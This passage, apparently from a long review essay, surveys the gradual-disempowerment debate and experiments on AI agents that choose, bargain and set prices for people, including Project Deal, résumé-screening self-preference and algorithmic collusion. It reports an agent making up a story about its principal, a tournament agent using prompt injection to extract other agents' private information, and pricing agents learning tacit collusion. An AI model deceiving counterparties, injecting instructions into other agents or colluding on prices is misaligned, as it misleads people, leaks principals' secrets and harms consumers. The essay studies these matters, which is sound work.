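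The premise about competition holds well for firms but only loosely for households. A trader on thin margins may go bankrupt if every sale waits for approval, but the seller can accept £10 less for her bicycle in return for approving the sale herself. She doesn't control the size of that discount, though, and it grows if every buyer's agent gives her five minutes to answer instead of 15.

People may also stop directing their agents because the agents do well. 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment*, an overview by a careers charity, describes a hypothetical company whose share price collapses after the board overrules its AI systems, because the AI systems' strategy was better. Officials might likewise find that they don't understand the systems behind a public service well enough to change them. In both scenarios, people keep their formal authority but their oversight is hollowed out.

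*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with language models, treats deference to an AI system as disempowering only if it leads to consequences such as a distorted picture of reality or value judgements that aren't really the person's own. It links these individual cases to the wider thesis through competition. If people working with AI outcompete people working alone but produce work that doesn't reflect human values, that kind of work will spread.

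A person can also lose her understanding of her own dealings when her agent does exactly what she wants. In the LessWrong discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, one commenter proposes a "Law of Conservation of Wisdom": an AI system that satisfies people's preferences won't supply wisdom they lack. If a seller dislikes reading about rejected offers, her agent will stop mentioning them. If it kept telling her, it would be overriding her wishes for her own good, which has its own problems.

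A commenter on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* thinks corrigible AI would avoid gradual disempowerment. In the commenter's sense, such an AI acts as an extension of its user, more like prosthetic legs than like someone who carries the user in a sedan chair. The commenter admits that nobody has a technical plan for building it. Corrigible AI would help users steer their agents, but an agent that handles 2,000 dealings a day would still complete almost all of them without its user watching.

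Kulveit and colleagues also predict that some parts of culture may become accessible only through AI, much as people now need a lawyer to deal with the courts. They suggest that legislation could become too complex for citizens to navigate without AI. Exclusion and the loss of oversight would then occur together, because people without AI couldn't take part and people with it couldn't follow what was happening.

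If the reinforcement premise holds, this is harder to correct. A person's shopping agent may also summarise her news and draft letters to her member of parliament. The company that supplies it then has some influence over what she buys, what she hears about the regulation of agents and how she responds to it. Kulveit and colleagues argue that links between institutions can spread harm as easily as contain it, and give the example of the tobacco industry, which used its money to influence governments and public attitudes. Using one institution to fix another can also backfire. If the state supports everyone whose wages disappear, people still have an income, but they come to depend on a state that no longer needs them.

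Universal delegation is neither necessary nor sufficient for this premise to hold. If a person used one company's agent for shopping and a rival's for news, neither company would have the same influence over her.

### Delegates as the remedy

Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop gradual disempowerment. They suggest measuring it, limiting AI's influence, strengthening people's influence, and researching how to keep whole systems of people and AI aligned with human interests. They expect limits, such as mandatory human oversight or a ban on AI ownership of assets, to be mostly stopgaps. People gain more from evading a limit when the activity it prevents is more valuable, and countries that impose limits may fall behind those that don't.

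"Gradual Disempowerment" proposes, among other measures to strengthen people's influence, "AI delegates" that would advocate faithfully for people while keeping up with the competition that is pushing them out. Using these delegates would still mean handing decisions to AI, which is the problem they are meant to address.

Delegates can both restore and reduce people's influence, because they address a different weakness from the one they may create. If people lose influence because they are too slow or too busy to take part, a fast and faithful delegate restores some of it. If they lose influence because no employer or government needs them, a delegate can only make the most of whatever votes, property and legal rights they still have. If their influence depended on understanding what was happening, delegation may reduce that influence.

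The tension is sharper between two of the proposals. The list that recommends AI delegates also recommends requiring AI systems or their outputs to be highly understandable to humans, so that people can still navigate law, science and official procedures themselves. But a delegate that stops to explain every step will struggle to keep up with rivals that don't. A workable compromise might be for delegates to explain only large, unusual or irreversible decisions, though somebody still has to decide which ones those are.

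Measuring disempowerment poses a similar difficulty. *Gradual Disempowerment* proposes, as one indicator, how much AI systems spend without human supervision. Under universal delegation, this would include most household shopping, whether the agents served people well or badly. The indicator therefore can't distinguish helpful augmentation from harmful displacement, a distinction the paper lists as an open research question.

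### What agents for everyone could do

Other writers see delegates more as a great improvement on the present than as a rescue. Their argument starts from transaction costs, the time and money that people spend finding one another, agreeing on terms and enforcing them. The economist Ronald Coase argued that if these costs were low enough, people could settle many conflicts through private bargains without regulation.

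Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Coasean Singularity?* that agents could reduce such costs dramatically. Someone who buys a home once a decade faces professionals who do deals every day. An agent that draws on millions of past transactions could give this buyer the negotiating power of someone who does deals often. Agents would also make it worth pursuing matters that people now drop because they take too much effort. For someone who has never been able to afford a lawyer or broker, or had time to spend an afternoon on hold, the right comparison is with having no representation at all, so it makes little sense to say that an agent takes away control.

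They also see limits, because an agent has to learn what its principal wants and when to act or ask. Learning what the principal wants is easier when the principal is selling a house, and mostly cares about price and speed, than when the principal is buying one and may care about dozens of things. They also allow that individually sensible choices can produce a poor overall result, as in the economic models of adoption, so they leave the net effect on welfare as an empirical question.

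Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity, extends the idea from shopping to politics in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*. He imagines a delivery lorry's agent paying a street's residents for the fumes, or taking another route if the payment is too high. A household with an asthmatic child could ask for more, and a neighbour in labour could pass without paying. The agents of 10,000 residents could form a coalition almost instantly to bargain with a factory that wants to increase its emissions.

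In an invented example of the last case, the factory would gain £3 million from the extra production, and the pollution would cost each of 10,000 residents £200, or £2 million in total. Before negotiating costs, any payment between those two sums would leave both sides better off. But if meetings, letters and lawyers cost £120 per resident, the total of £1.2 million exceeds the £1 million to be gained, so there is no deal. Agents that do the same work for £1 per resident make the deal possible. With a payment of £2.5 million, each resident would be £49 better off after the harm and the agent's fee.

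This assumes that the residents have a right to clean air. If the factory had a right to pollute instead, the residents would have to pay it at least £3 million to prevent £2 million of harm, so they wouldn't. The factory pollutes in both cases, but in the second the residents get nothing. Krier acknowledges that the starting allocation of rights affects who ends up richer, and says choosing it is a task for democratic politics.

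The Coasean case therefore depends on a state that still answers to its citizens, which is doubtful if the disempowerment thesis is right. Krier discusses a version of this problem, in which rulers can't credibly promise not to abuse their power later because nobody above them can enforce the promise. He hopes agents would help by making abuses more visible and auditing the government automatically. That would work if officials fear exposure, and they fear it mostly because they need voters, taxpayers and staff.

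Poor people may also sell their rights too cheaply because they need the cash. One reader of the essay objects, on the Cosmos Institute's site, that a world of contracts for everything might favour whoever has the best agent. Krier proposes publicly funded vouchers for agents, possibly with a guaranteed "right to an agent". Vouchers would solve much of the access problem, but the state would then fund many people's representation against itself. Public defenders already work this way, with mixed results.

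Krier relies mainly on competition to keep agents loyal, reasoning that users will abandon an agent that serves somebody else. Stocker and Lehr (2025) use the term "shadow principals" for the developers, platforms and advertisers whose aims may also shape an agent. A user can leave because of their influence only if she notices it, but the bicycle seller would never have learned about the £195 offer. Leaving is also harder if her agent has learned her preferences over years and she can't take that record with her, though Krier does want users to control it.

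This vision has public funding in the UK, where the research funder ARIA has a programme whose thesis (Obadia, 2026) envisages agents as people's "faithful representatives". Nora Ammann, one of Kulveit's co-authors, also listed ARIA as an affiliation, so the optimists and pessimists about delegates overlap somewhat.

### Do smarter agents make cooperation easier?

The factory's neighbours all want roughly the same thing, but the problem is harder when each side gains by outdoing the others. Replying to critics of the thesis on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, one of its co-authors writes that even fully loyal personal representatives won't necessarily solve important collective action problems in people's favour. The co-author isn't certain, and says the disagreement depends on whether such problems get easier or harder as everyone gets smarter together.

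The co-author's example is an arms race between neighbouring states that all have AI diplomats. The diplomats might find a settlement that human negotiators would miss. They might also race to make threats they can't take back, or states with weaker diplomats might reject a complicated agreement for fear that it would eventually leave them powerless.

In a second example, monkeys living in a valuable forest have human advocates in a nearby city. The advocates are entirely sincere, but other people and companies put growth first and get richer. The advocates can't always take part in that growth, so their constituency becomes less important. The monkeys gradually lose the forest to bids and taxes, and even those with investments eventually have to sell and lose what they have left to rent.

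The analogy illustrates the difference between loyalty and bargaining power well. It is weaker as a prediction, because the monkeys never owned the city or wrote its laws, whereas people start out owning nearly everything. How well it applies depends on whether people keep that ownership.

### Would owners keep control?

In the discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, doubts that people as a whole would lose control if developers can cheaply make an AI system serve the person it works for. He argues that shareholders, board members and politicians would then ask their AI systems whether a change threatens their power, and would oppose it if it does. They needn't coordinate, since each has a selfish reason to act. Greenblatt does worry that a few people will use AI to seize power, and he accepts that the result may be extremely unequal.

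Another commenter there asks for a concrete account of how shareholders would lose the profits of extremely productive AI-run companies. The commenter also asks what would stop a politician from winning an election by promising to feed people instead of building gold statues for AI gods.

The co-authors dispute the view of power behind these questions. One replies that chief executives and prime ministers often serve their institutions rather than control them, and that organisations, not individuals, develop and deploy most AI. An AI system loyal to an organisation may entrench whatever the organisation already rewards. Another thinks that stopping to ask for advice will be uncompetitive once AI systems can simulate a human meeting in seconds. *Gradual Disempowerment* cites Beren Millidge's argument that owning capital isn't enough to keep power in times of rapid growth, since England's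 landed aristocracy lost power to industrial entrepreneurs despite its head start.

Greenblatt answers that owners don't need to slow anything down. If the AI system is loyal, they can let it make every decision and still own the results. He adds that waste and bad incentives may destroy some of their wealth, but he doesn't see why these would move control from people to something else.

His answer is strong if loyalty can be assumed. But it gives up the ability to follow what the system does, so owners cannot check that assumption. The dispute is mainly over the fourth premise, that institutions drift once they stop depending on people, and partly over how much control their leaders have now.

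Who is right matters less for the bicycle seller. Greenblatt's argument explains how some people might keep power, but he has in mind those who run companies and governments. The aristocrats in Millidge's example also lost out to other people. A future in which a few thousand owners control everything through loyal agents might avoid the extinction that Kulveit and colleagues fear and still leave nearly everyone with no influence over collective outcomes.

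Voters could change that, as the question about the gold statues suggests, but only if they recognise the problem in time and act together. The commenter who proposed the law about wisdom notes that the race continues if half of all decision-makers let their AI systems negotiate a treaty against cutting corners on oversight and the other half refuse to join.

### How quickly could it happen?

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes gradual scenarios for assuming that AI keeps progressing without interruption while people lose power. These two trends could well interfere with each other. If firms replace so many experts that nobody catches their agents' mistakes, some of those firms will fail, and the survivors may hire people again. That would restore part of the dependence on people in the first premise, but only if the failures become visible while there are still experts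 to hire.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) challenge the timetable more broadly in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on how fast the technology improves. If AI speeds up drug discovery, for example, clinical trials will still take years unless regulators change how drugs are tested. The essay builds on *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), in which Narayanan and Kapoor compared AI to electricity and the internet.

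Their position mostly concerns the third premise, that competition rewards removing people. Competition can't reward a firm for replacing its staff if the law requires a human signature, customers refuse to deal with a machine, or the firm would need ten years to reorganise. Consumers have likewise been much slower to rely on agents than to sign up for them.

Kapoor and colleagues don't regard slowness as a solution. They see existing institutions as a source of stability that needs serious reform, and they criticise people who defend the status quo for its own sake. They want resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, to be central to managing AI's risks, with AI alignment as only one defence among many. Their position is closer to Kulveit and colleagues' call for reform than the difference in tone suggests, because both want action well beyond the design of individual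 AI systems.

Slow change also protects people only if agents must wait for the slow institution before they act. A bank that must get a customer's confirmation before sending a large payment keeps her in charge of that payment, however fast her agent becomes. But if a regulator takes two years to investigate the price of used bicycles, agents keep trading in the meantime. Kulveit and colleagues expect regulation to lag behind deployment in this way, and the delay matters more as more trade passes between agents.

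## Experiments in which agents choose and bargain for people

In the economic models' hypothetical contest, an assisted person had a 70% chance of beating an unassisted rival. Several research teams have measured this kind of advantage in experiments where AI systems choose between offers. Others have let agents bargain for people, in some cases over real belongings. The bargaining experiments also show whether people can tell how well their agents did.

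### Choosing between descriptions

Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, gave language models pairs of texts about the same item, one written by a person and one by a language model, and asked which item they would recommend. The items were 109 products from an online shop, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. Models writing product advertisements received only a list of features that GPT-4 had extracted from the human version, not the original prose. Models writing abstracts received the rest of the paper and wrote a new abstract of roughly the same length as the original. The choosing model received each pair twice, in opposite orders.

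Some of the AI-written texts may simply have been better. To allow for this, 13 research assistants made the same choices without knowing which texts were written by AI.

| Item | GPT-4's text: people chose it | GPT-4's text: AI systems chose it | GPT-3.5's text: people chose it | GPT-3.5's text: AI systems chose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Products** | 36% | 89% | 29% | 66% |
| **Papers** | 61% | 78% | 49% | 60% |
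| **Films** | 58% | 70% | 57% | 56% |

The human choices give a rough estimate of how much better the AI text is. If AI systems choose it far more often than people do, quality probably doesn't explain the difference. This reasoning is strongest for products, where the gap is 53 percentage points with GPT-4's texts. For films the gap is small, and it disappears with GPT-3.5's texts. The film comparison is also the least reliable, because the models wrote their summaries from only a title and a year and may have covered different parts of the plot.

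Only six people judged each kind of item, and they were assistants hired through a job board, not shoppers spending their own money. A gap of 12 points could easily arise because those six happened to be unusual, but a gap of 53 points is much harder to explain that way.

The true bias may also be larger than the table suggests. Many models tend to pick whichever text comes first, and GPT-4 did so in 73% of its film choices. Laurito and colleagues give the example of a model that picks the first text 80% of the time, whoever wrote it, and picks the AI text in 90% of the remaining cases. Because each pair is shown in both orders, half of its first-place picks are AI texts, so its measured preference is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 58%, well below the 90% it shows when position doesn't decide the choice.

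GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are old models, and the others in the experiment date from 2024, so these percentages may not hold for the agents on sale in 2026. They do show that AI systems can favour AI-written text when people don't.

The preference may also depend on whether the model knows who the author is. *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias*, a University of Zurich summary of research done there, reports that models changed their judgement of identical texts when told the source. They generally trusted people more than other AI systems and were strongly biased against Chinese authorship. Labelling marketplace listings as human-written or AI-written might therefore reduce the disadvantage of sellers who write without AI, though labels that revealed more about the author could do harm.

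Laurito and colleagues describe two scenarios in which the bias would matter. In the conservative one, AI systems remain assistants that companies and institutions use to sift large numbers of applications, papers or offers, and anyone who writes without AI help is more likely to lose out. The price of that help becomes a "gate tax". Laurito and colleagues consider this tax unfair even to people who can afford it, because they are paying to avoid a defect in someone else's software.

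In the other scenario, which they call speculative, access is restricted. The companies that own the best models keep them for their own use or for autonomous agents that trade independently. These agents and companies favour one another's texts and gradually stop dealing with everyone else. Universal delegation would end exclusion in the conservative scenario, though everyone would have to pay the tax. Under restricted access it might not, because each person could have an agent and still be unable to buy the kind that gets chosen.

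Competition might correct the bias, since a shop whose AI buyer falls for well-written descriptions of poor products should lose money. The economist Gary Becker showed that the effects of employers' prejudice likewise disappear over time under perfect competition. But Laurito and colleagues point to later models in which prejudice persists because markets have frictions or people make mistakes. And if competing shops all use AI models with the same bias, none gains an advantage by being less biased.

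### Résumés and the wrong model

Job applicants already use AI to polish their résumés, and employers use it to screen them. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, took 2,245 résumés that jobseekers had written before language models came into wide use. Several models each wrote a new version of the short summary at the top, based on the rest of the résumé. A model then compared its own summary with the human one and chose the one it judged stronger.

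The larger models had a self-preference of 67% to 82%. This is the probability that a model chooses its own summary minus the probability that it chooses the human one, after controlling for features such as length, tone and vocabulary. At 82%, the model chooses its own summary 91% of the time and the human one 9% of the time. At 67%, it chooses its own about 83% of the time. Smaller models had much weaker preferences, and the smallest had none, so the bias may not fade as models improve.

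Controls of this kind can't capture everything that makes a summary good, so Xu and colleagues had 18 people judge some of the pairs. The three models in this check consistently chose their own summaries, even where the human judges thought the jobseeker's version was better.

Xu and colleagues simulated employers in 24 occupations to estimate the effect on jobs. Each employer shortlisted four of ten résumés for interview. The résumés came from five candidates, each with one human-written and one AI-written summary. An unbiased evaluator would shortlist two of each kind on average. Candidates who used the evaluator's own model were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted, with the largest gaps in fields such as sales and accounting. If these percentages are relative differences between the two groups' chances, the AI-written versions took between 2.2 and 2.5 of the four places.

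This advantage is far smaller than the 91 to 9 split in the paired test. One likely reason is that the paired test isolates the writing, while the simulated employer also compares candidates with different qualifications. No recruiter looks at the shortlist in the simulation, and nobody gets or loses a job.

If every applicant uses AI, a preference for AI over human writing no longer puts any of them at a disadvantage. But applicants may then lose out because they used a different model from the evaluator's. The table gives the difference between how often each evaluator chose its own summary and how often it chose a rival model's, before and after controlling for quality.

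| Evaluator | Rival summary by | Gap before controls | Gap after controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| **DeepSeek-V3** | Llama 3.3 | +69 points | +15.5 points |
| **DeepSeek-V3** | GPT-4o | +28 points | +12 points |
| **GPT-4o** | Llama 3.3 | +45 points | No strong preference |
| **GPT-4o** | DeepSeek-V3 | −39 points | Prefers the rival |
| **Llama 3.3** | GPT-4o | +1.6 points | Little preference |
| **Llama 3.3** | DeepSeek-V3 | −6.7 points | Little preference |

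These gaps are smaller and less consistent than the gaps between AI and human writing. Using the employer's model isn't always best, since an applicant facing GPT-4o would have done better with DeepSeek-V3 than with GPT-4o itself. All three evaluators leaned towards DeepSeek-V3's summaries, so it may have written what AI evaluators like. When Xu and colleagues used human judgements of quality instead of statistical controls, none of the self-preferences between models was statistically significant, though the samples were small.

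The gap before controls is the one that matters to applicants, because a legitimate reason for the evaluator's preference for another model's prose doesn't help someone who has been rejected. A gap of 12 points means winning 56% of comparisons instead of 50%, while a gap of 69 points means winning more than 84%. Even if everyone had access to some AI model, there could still be the inequality between better and worse agents that Sharp and colleagues describe. Applicants also rarely know which model will read their résumés.

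Employers can reduce AI evaluators' preference for AI over human writing. When Xu and colleagues told the models to ignore who had written the text, GPT-4o's self-preference fell from 82% to 61% and Llama's from 79% to 30%. Having GPT-4o vote with two much smaller models reduced its self-preference to 30%.

Some of the reduction in bias from the vote could come from making the decision more random, because two judges who tossed coins would also have reduced it. They would both choose the AI text a quarter of the time, and half the time they would disagree and leave the decision to GPT-4o. The panel would then choose the AI text in 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.91 = 70.5% of cases, a self-preference of 41%. A more random decision is fairer to human writers, but it doesn't help an employer find the best candidate.

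### A market of agents

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested trade between AI agents using people's real belongings. In December 2025, 69 employees in the company's San Francisco office each talked to Claude for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. Each agent had $100 to spend. The agents then posted listings, made offers and haggled in ordinary language on Slack, an office messaging service.

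Principals gave instructions at the start, and nobody approved a deal or stepped in while the market was running. Anthropic says it does not think people should deploy agents this way, but the lack of oversight makes the experiment a useful extreme case.

Anthropic ran four copies of the market at the same time. In two of them, everyone's agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most advanced model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. Participants did not know about the different models or which copy was real until they had finished a survey. The real copy was one of the two in which everyone had Opus. Its agents made 186 deals from more than 500 listed items, for a total of just over $4,000, and the employees then met to hand over the goods.

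The deals ranged from a bag of 19 ping-pong balls to a snowboard identical to one the buyer already owned. Two agents arranged for an employee to spend a day with a colleague's dog, and one of them made up a story about having just moved house. The story was harmless, but it gave a colleague false information about the person the agent represented, who had no chance to correct it.

In the two mixed markets, people with Opus did better. The p-value in the table is the probability of a difference at least this large if the choice of model had no effect.

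| Outcome | Estimated effect of having Opus instead of Haiku | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| **Deals per person** | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| **Chance of selling a listed item** | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
| **Price received for the same item** | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| **Price paid for the same item** | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |
| **Satisfaction with a deal (1 to 7)** | 0.22 higher | 0.378 |

The price estimates use all 782 deals from the four markets. The average item cost about $20, so a weaker agent cost its user roughly 12% or 13% of the price. In a more extreme case, the same seller's broken folding bicycle went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. Participants in the real market averaged between five and six purchases and sales combined, so at these rates someone with Haiku would have lost about $14, plus whatever the missed deals were worth.

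The price estimates also illustrate the trap in the adoption example. If the effects of the two sides' models are additive, the estimates imply the following changes relative to a deal between two Haiku agents.

| | Buyer has Haiku | Buyer has Opus |
|---|---|---|
| **Seller has Haiku** | No change | $2.45 lower |
| **Seller has Opus** | $2.68 higher | $0.23 higher |

Each side gains by upgrading to a better model, but if both upgrade, the price barely changes and both have paid for the upgrade.

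Stronger agents could still make everyone better off by finding trades that weaker ones miss. Opus users completed about two more deals each, but some of these may have been deals that Haiku users in the same market would otherwise have made. The real market, where everyone had Opus, produced 186 deals, while the other three averaged about 199. The comparison is rough because one of those three was also all-Opus, but it doesn't suggest that the better model greatly increased the total number of deals.

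### Why the losers could not tell

People represented by Haiku barely seemed to notice that they were doing worse. Participants rated the fairness of each deal on a scale from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). Deals by Opus averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku 4.06. Twenty-eight participants had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other. When they ranked the two markets by everything their agents had bought and sold, 17 put the Opus market first and 11 the Haiku market.

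Anthropic concludes that people disadvantaged by such a gap might not realise it. The survey supports this, but the near-identical fairness scores are weaker evidence than they appear. If one end of the scale meant that a deal favoured the buyer and the other that it favoured the seller, deals in which Haiku overpaid and deals in which it sold too cheaply would cancel out in the average.

The survey also has too few rankings to settle the matter. With 28 people, a standard test could rule out chance only if at least 20 preferred the Opus market, and 17 (61%) did. Even if 61% of people in general notice and prefer the better agent's results, a sample this small would detect that only about one time in six. So the survey shows that any awareness of the difference was weak, but not that people had none.

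There is good reason to expect that people will often not notice when their agent gets them a worse deal, because a completed deal doesn't show what a better agent would have got. The person who sold the folding bicycle for $38 could compare that price with her minimum, her memory of what such things cost and perhaps the log. None of these would show that another agent could have got $65 from the same buyer. If the log recorded only a few polite messages and an agreement, it would look like a smooth sale.

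Sellers would need many sales to learn from experience that one agent gets better prices than another. Suppose the prices of comparable items vary with a standard deviation of $10 (an invented figure) for reasons unrelated to the agent. A seller would need about 220 sales with each of two agents to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $2.68. Most people sell a bicycle once every few years. Anthropic could detect the difference with far less data because it sold the same items several times with different agents, which ordinary sellers can't do.

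The participants had more information than most principals would. They saw their results from all four markets before answering, and the Haiku users still didn't clearly rate their deals lower. But the four sets of results contained different items, so preferring the Haiku results is not always a mistake. Someone may reasonably prefer a market in which she paid slightly too much for a book she loved.

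Anthropic found the price gap easily, so the experiment does not show that nobody could follow what was happening. A marketplace, consumer group or regulator could also find such a gap by sending different agents to buy the same goods. The people affected would need this kind of comparison because they could not detect the gap from their own deals, however closely they looked.

Some failures are much easier to see. *The Art of the Automated Negotiation*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), describes simulated bargaining in which a buyer wanted to spend $500 on an iPhone that normally costs about $1,000, and the agent bought it for $900. Anyone would notice such an overspend, though perhaps only after the money had gone. In the same research, buyers with weaker agents paid around 2% more in retail negotiations than when the buyer's and seller's agents were equally capable,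 a much smaller loss than in Project Deal and even harder to notice.

### Can principals steer with instructions?

Participants in Project Deal could influence their agents only through the interview beforehand. Some wanted a friendly negotiator, partly because they would be dealing with colleagues, and others told their agents to start with very low offers. Aggressive instructions had no statistically significant effect on whether items sold or on what buyers paid. Sellers who gave them got about $6 more per item, but nearly all of this came from their asking prices, which were about $26 higher than those of other sellers.

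The agents could follow instructions about style. One employee asked his agent to play an exasperated cowboy down on his luck, and it stayed in character throughout. But the style of bargaining apparently had little effect on the result, whereas asking for a higher price may have had one. The sample was small enough to miss a modest effect, and Anthropic notes that its finding is in some tension with Imas, Lee and Misra (2025), who found that people's prompting strategies affect how well their agents do.

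A much larger tournament also found that instructions matter. Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, had 253 people write instructions for agents that all ran on the same model, GPT-4o-mini. Every agent negotiated with every other over the price of a chair, the terms of a tenancy and a job offer. The tenancy and the job each had several terms, so both sides could gain by giving way on what mattered less to them. An early version of the study reported about 120,000 negotiations, and MIT Sloan, the business school where one of the researchers teaches, puts the total in the published version at more than 180,000.

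Vaccaro and colleagues scored the instructions for warmth, meaning how much they emphasised friendliness and understanding of the other side's needs. Warm agents reached agreement more often. In the negotiations with several terms, this also gave them better results overall, because agents that made no deal got nothing. But when they did make a deal, warm agents got less from it, while dominant agents got more. The participants chose their own wording, so people who wrote warm instructions may also have written better ones in other respects.

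This pattern could mislead a principal who reviews only completed deals. Suppose (with invented numbers) that a warm agent reaches a deal in 90% of its negotiations and gains £40 from each deal, while a dominant one reaches a deal in 60% and gains £55. The warm agent earns an average of £36 per negotiation and the dominant one £33. A principal who sees only the completed deals would choose the dominant agent and be worse off. To judge her agent properly, she needs a log that includes failed negotiations.

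Another agent in the tournament, "Inject+Voss", used prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in a message so that another AI system obeys them. This tactic would not work on people. MIT Sloan reports that the agent got others to reveal private information by assuring them that what they wrote would stay hidden, and that it was especially good at claiming value for its own side. Vaccaro concludes that AI agents prepare more thoroughly and consistently than people but can easily be tricked into giving away secrets. GPT-4o-mini was a small model even in 2024, and newer agents may be harder to trick.

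The bicycle seller would hardly notice a leak like this. Suppose the buyer would pay up to £210 and the seller's minimum is £160. Two equally good agents would settle halfway, at £185. If the seller's agent reveals her minimum, the buyer's agent can offer £161. She loses £24, yet the sale meets both of her instructions, since the price is above £160 and the bicycle is gone by Sunday.

The findings from the tournament and Project Deal are compatible. Vaccaro and colleagues gave every agent the same model, so differences between agents had to come from their instructions, which entrants had days to test and refine. Most employees in Project Deal gave their agents a few quick wishes. What an ordinary user says in a short chat may make little difference, even if an expert's carefully tested instructions make a big one.

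### What an agent knows about its principal

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) was a more controlled follow-up. Employees in six offices each brought in a book to give away, talked to Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read, and sent an agent to trade for something they would enjoy. They also ranked ten books themselves, so that Anthropic could compare their rankings with the agent's estimate of their preferences.

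The agent's ranking agreed with its principal's on 61% of pairs. The typical agent therefore got about 27 of the 45 pairs of books right, compared with 22 or 23 expected by chance. Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for such a short conversation, and it may be, since reading tastes are hard to predict. But an agent that gets nearly two in five pairs wrong could easily swap away a book its principal would rather have kept.

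Anthropic found that the agents traded well with the information they had, and that the market fell short mostly because the agents knew too little about the people they represented. This loss differs from the one in Project Deal because agents that know their principals better can make both sides happier with the same books. It is also easier to notice, at least in this case, because the principal knows whether she enjoyed the book.

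Longer conversations would presumably help, but they would take up some of the time delegation is meant to save and give the agent more private information that it could leak. For example, an agent told that its principal is moving abroad on Friday can better choose between a quick sale and a high price. But if another agent tricks it into revealing the date, the principal would have been better off not mentioning the move.

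Anthropic also reran each trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. As in Project Deal, how well agents negotiated depended more on the model than on the instructions. If this holds more widely, ordinary people can influence their results more by choosing an agent than by instructing it, so comparisons between agents would help them more than advice on phrasing their wishes. That would also be more reason to worry about some people having better agents than others.

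Anthropic sells both the stronger and the weaker models in these experiments, so it has a commercial interest in the finding that a better model gets better deals. The direction of the result is plausible and consistent with the Stanford research, but other groups' estimates of its size would be valuable. Yale researchers have run 15,000 simulated negotiations among five leading models to find out which does best and why. Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026) notes that the university's announcement names neither the models nor the winner.

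### Compared with people bargaining for themselves

None of these bargaining results shows whether people who delegated did worse than they would have by haggling themselves. Project Deal compared agents with other agents. On their own, its participants might have made fewer or worse deals, and many would probably not have bothered. Most said they would take part again, and 46% said they would pay for such a service.

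*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026) compared 216 people, several leading language models and purpose-built statistical agents in the same bargaining games. People and language models achieved similar total gains within their own groups, though the language models tended to make more conservative offers. The statistical agents gained the most, by making aggressive proposals that the others often rejected.

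If similar results held outside the laboratory, having language models negotiate would save people a lot of time without much reducing the total gains. But the same total can be divided unequally between the two sides, and someone who delegates may not see the offers as they come in, as she would if she bargained for herself.

The market experiments also had unusually favourable conditions. The traders in Project Deal were volunteers from an AI company who were comfortable with agents and had to face each other at work afterwards. Nobody was running a business, trying to trick other people's agents or paying to influence them. Anthropic itself warns that companies may learn to optimise their offers for agents' attention, much as they do for people's. A week was too short for anyone to switch agents after bad results, so the experiment can't show whether competition would drive out the weaker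 ones.

The selection experiments had many more trials but no real consequences. No one bought a recommended product and returned it, or hired a shortlisted candidate who then couldn't do the job. In practice, feedback from such failures might reduce the bias, provided someone traces them back to the software that made the choice.

The small stakes are the hardest limitation to account for. The median item in Project Deal cost $12, so even a participant who suspected a bad deal had little reason to investigate. If losses grew in proportion to the price, a buyer with a weaker agent would overpay for a £300,000 house by £6,000 at the Stanford rate and by more than £36,000 at the Project Deal rate. Neither rate necessarily applies to houses, because buyers have surveys, records of past sales and usually professional help. A buyer would also check far more carefully before spending that much.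 But she may buy only two or three houses in her life, so she has even less chance than the bicycle seller to learn from experience whether her agent is any good.

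## Simulated agent populations and outcomes nobody chose

*Who governs the swarm?* (Baronchelli, 2026) argues that even if every agent follows its principal's instructions, the principals together do not control what happens. The essay borrows from Thomas Hobbes, who wrote that a representative acting with authority binds the person represented. In the same way, an AI agent that buys a bicycle within its instructions binds its principal. But when thousands of agents deal with one another, they settle on going prices, standard terms and shared ideas of what counts as a serious offer. Although people authorised each bargain, nobody authorised these prevailing terms, which limit what any agent can get.

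People also produce collective outcomes that nobody chose, such as the going rate for used bicycles. The argument therefore needs evidence that agents produce worse collective outcomes than people do, or outcomes that are harder to correct. Baronchelli relies largely on simulations, including some by his own research group.

### High prices without an agreement

Much of the research uses a simple market in which a few firms sell similar products. The firms set their prices at the same time, see the results and repeat. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, let Q-learning programs set the prices. These programs try different prices and keep a running estimate of how profitable each one is in each situation. They couldn't communicate, but they consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price, at which no firm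 could gain by changing its own price alone. When one firm cut its price, the others punished it with a period of low prices and then gradually returned to high ones.

Q-learning programs need long training, and competitors can exploit them, so it was unclear whether firms would really use them. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put language models in the same market. With two firms, a unit cost of 1 and prices p₁ and p₂, firm 1 sells

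100 × e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / [e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1]

units per round, where the 1 represents customers who buy nothing. The formula gives these profits:

| Prices | Firm 1's profit | Firm 2's profit |
|---|---|---|
| **Both charge the competitive price, 1.47** | 22 | 22 |
| **Both charge what a monopolist owning both would, 1.92** | 34 | 34 |
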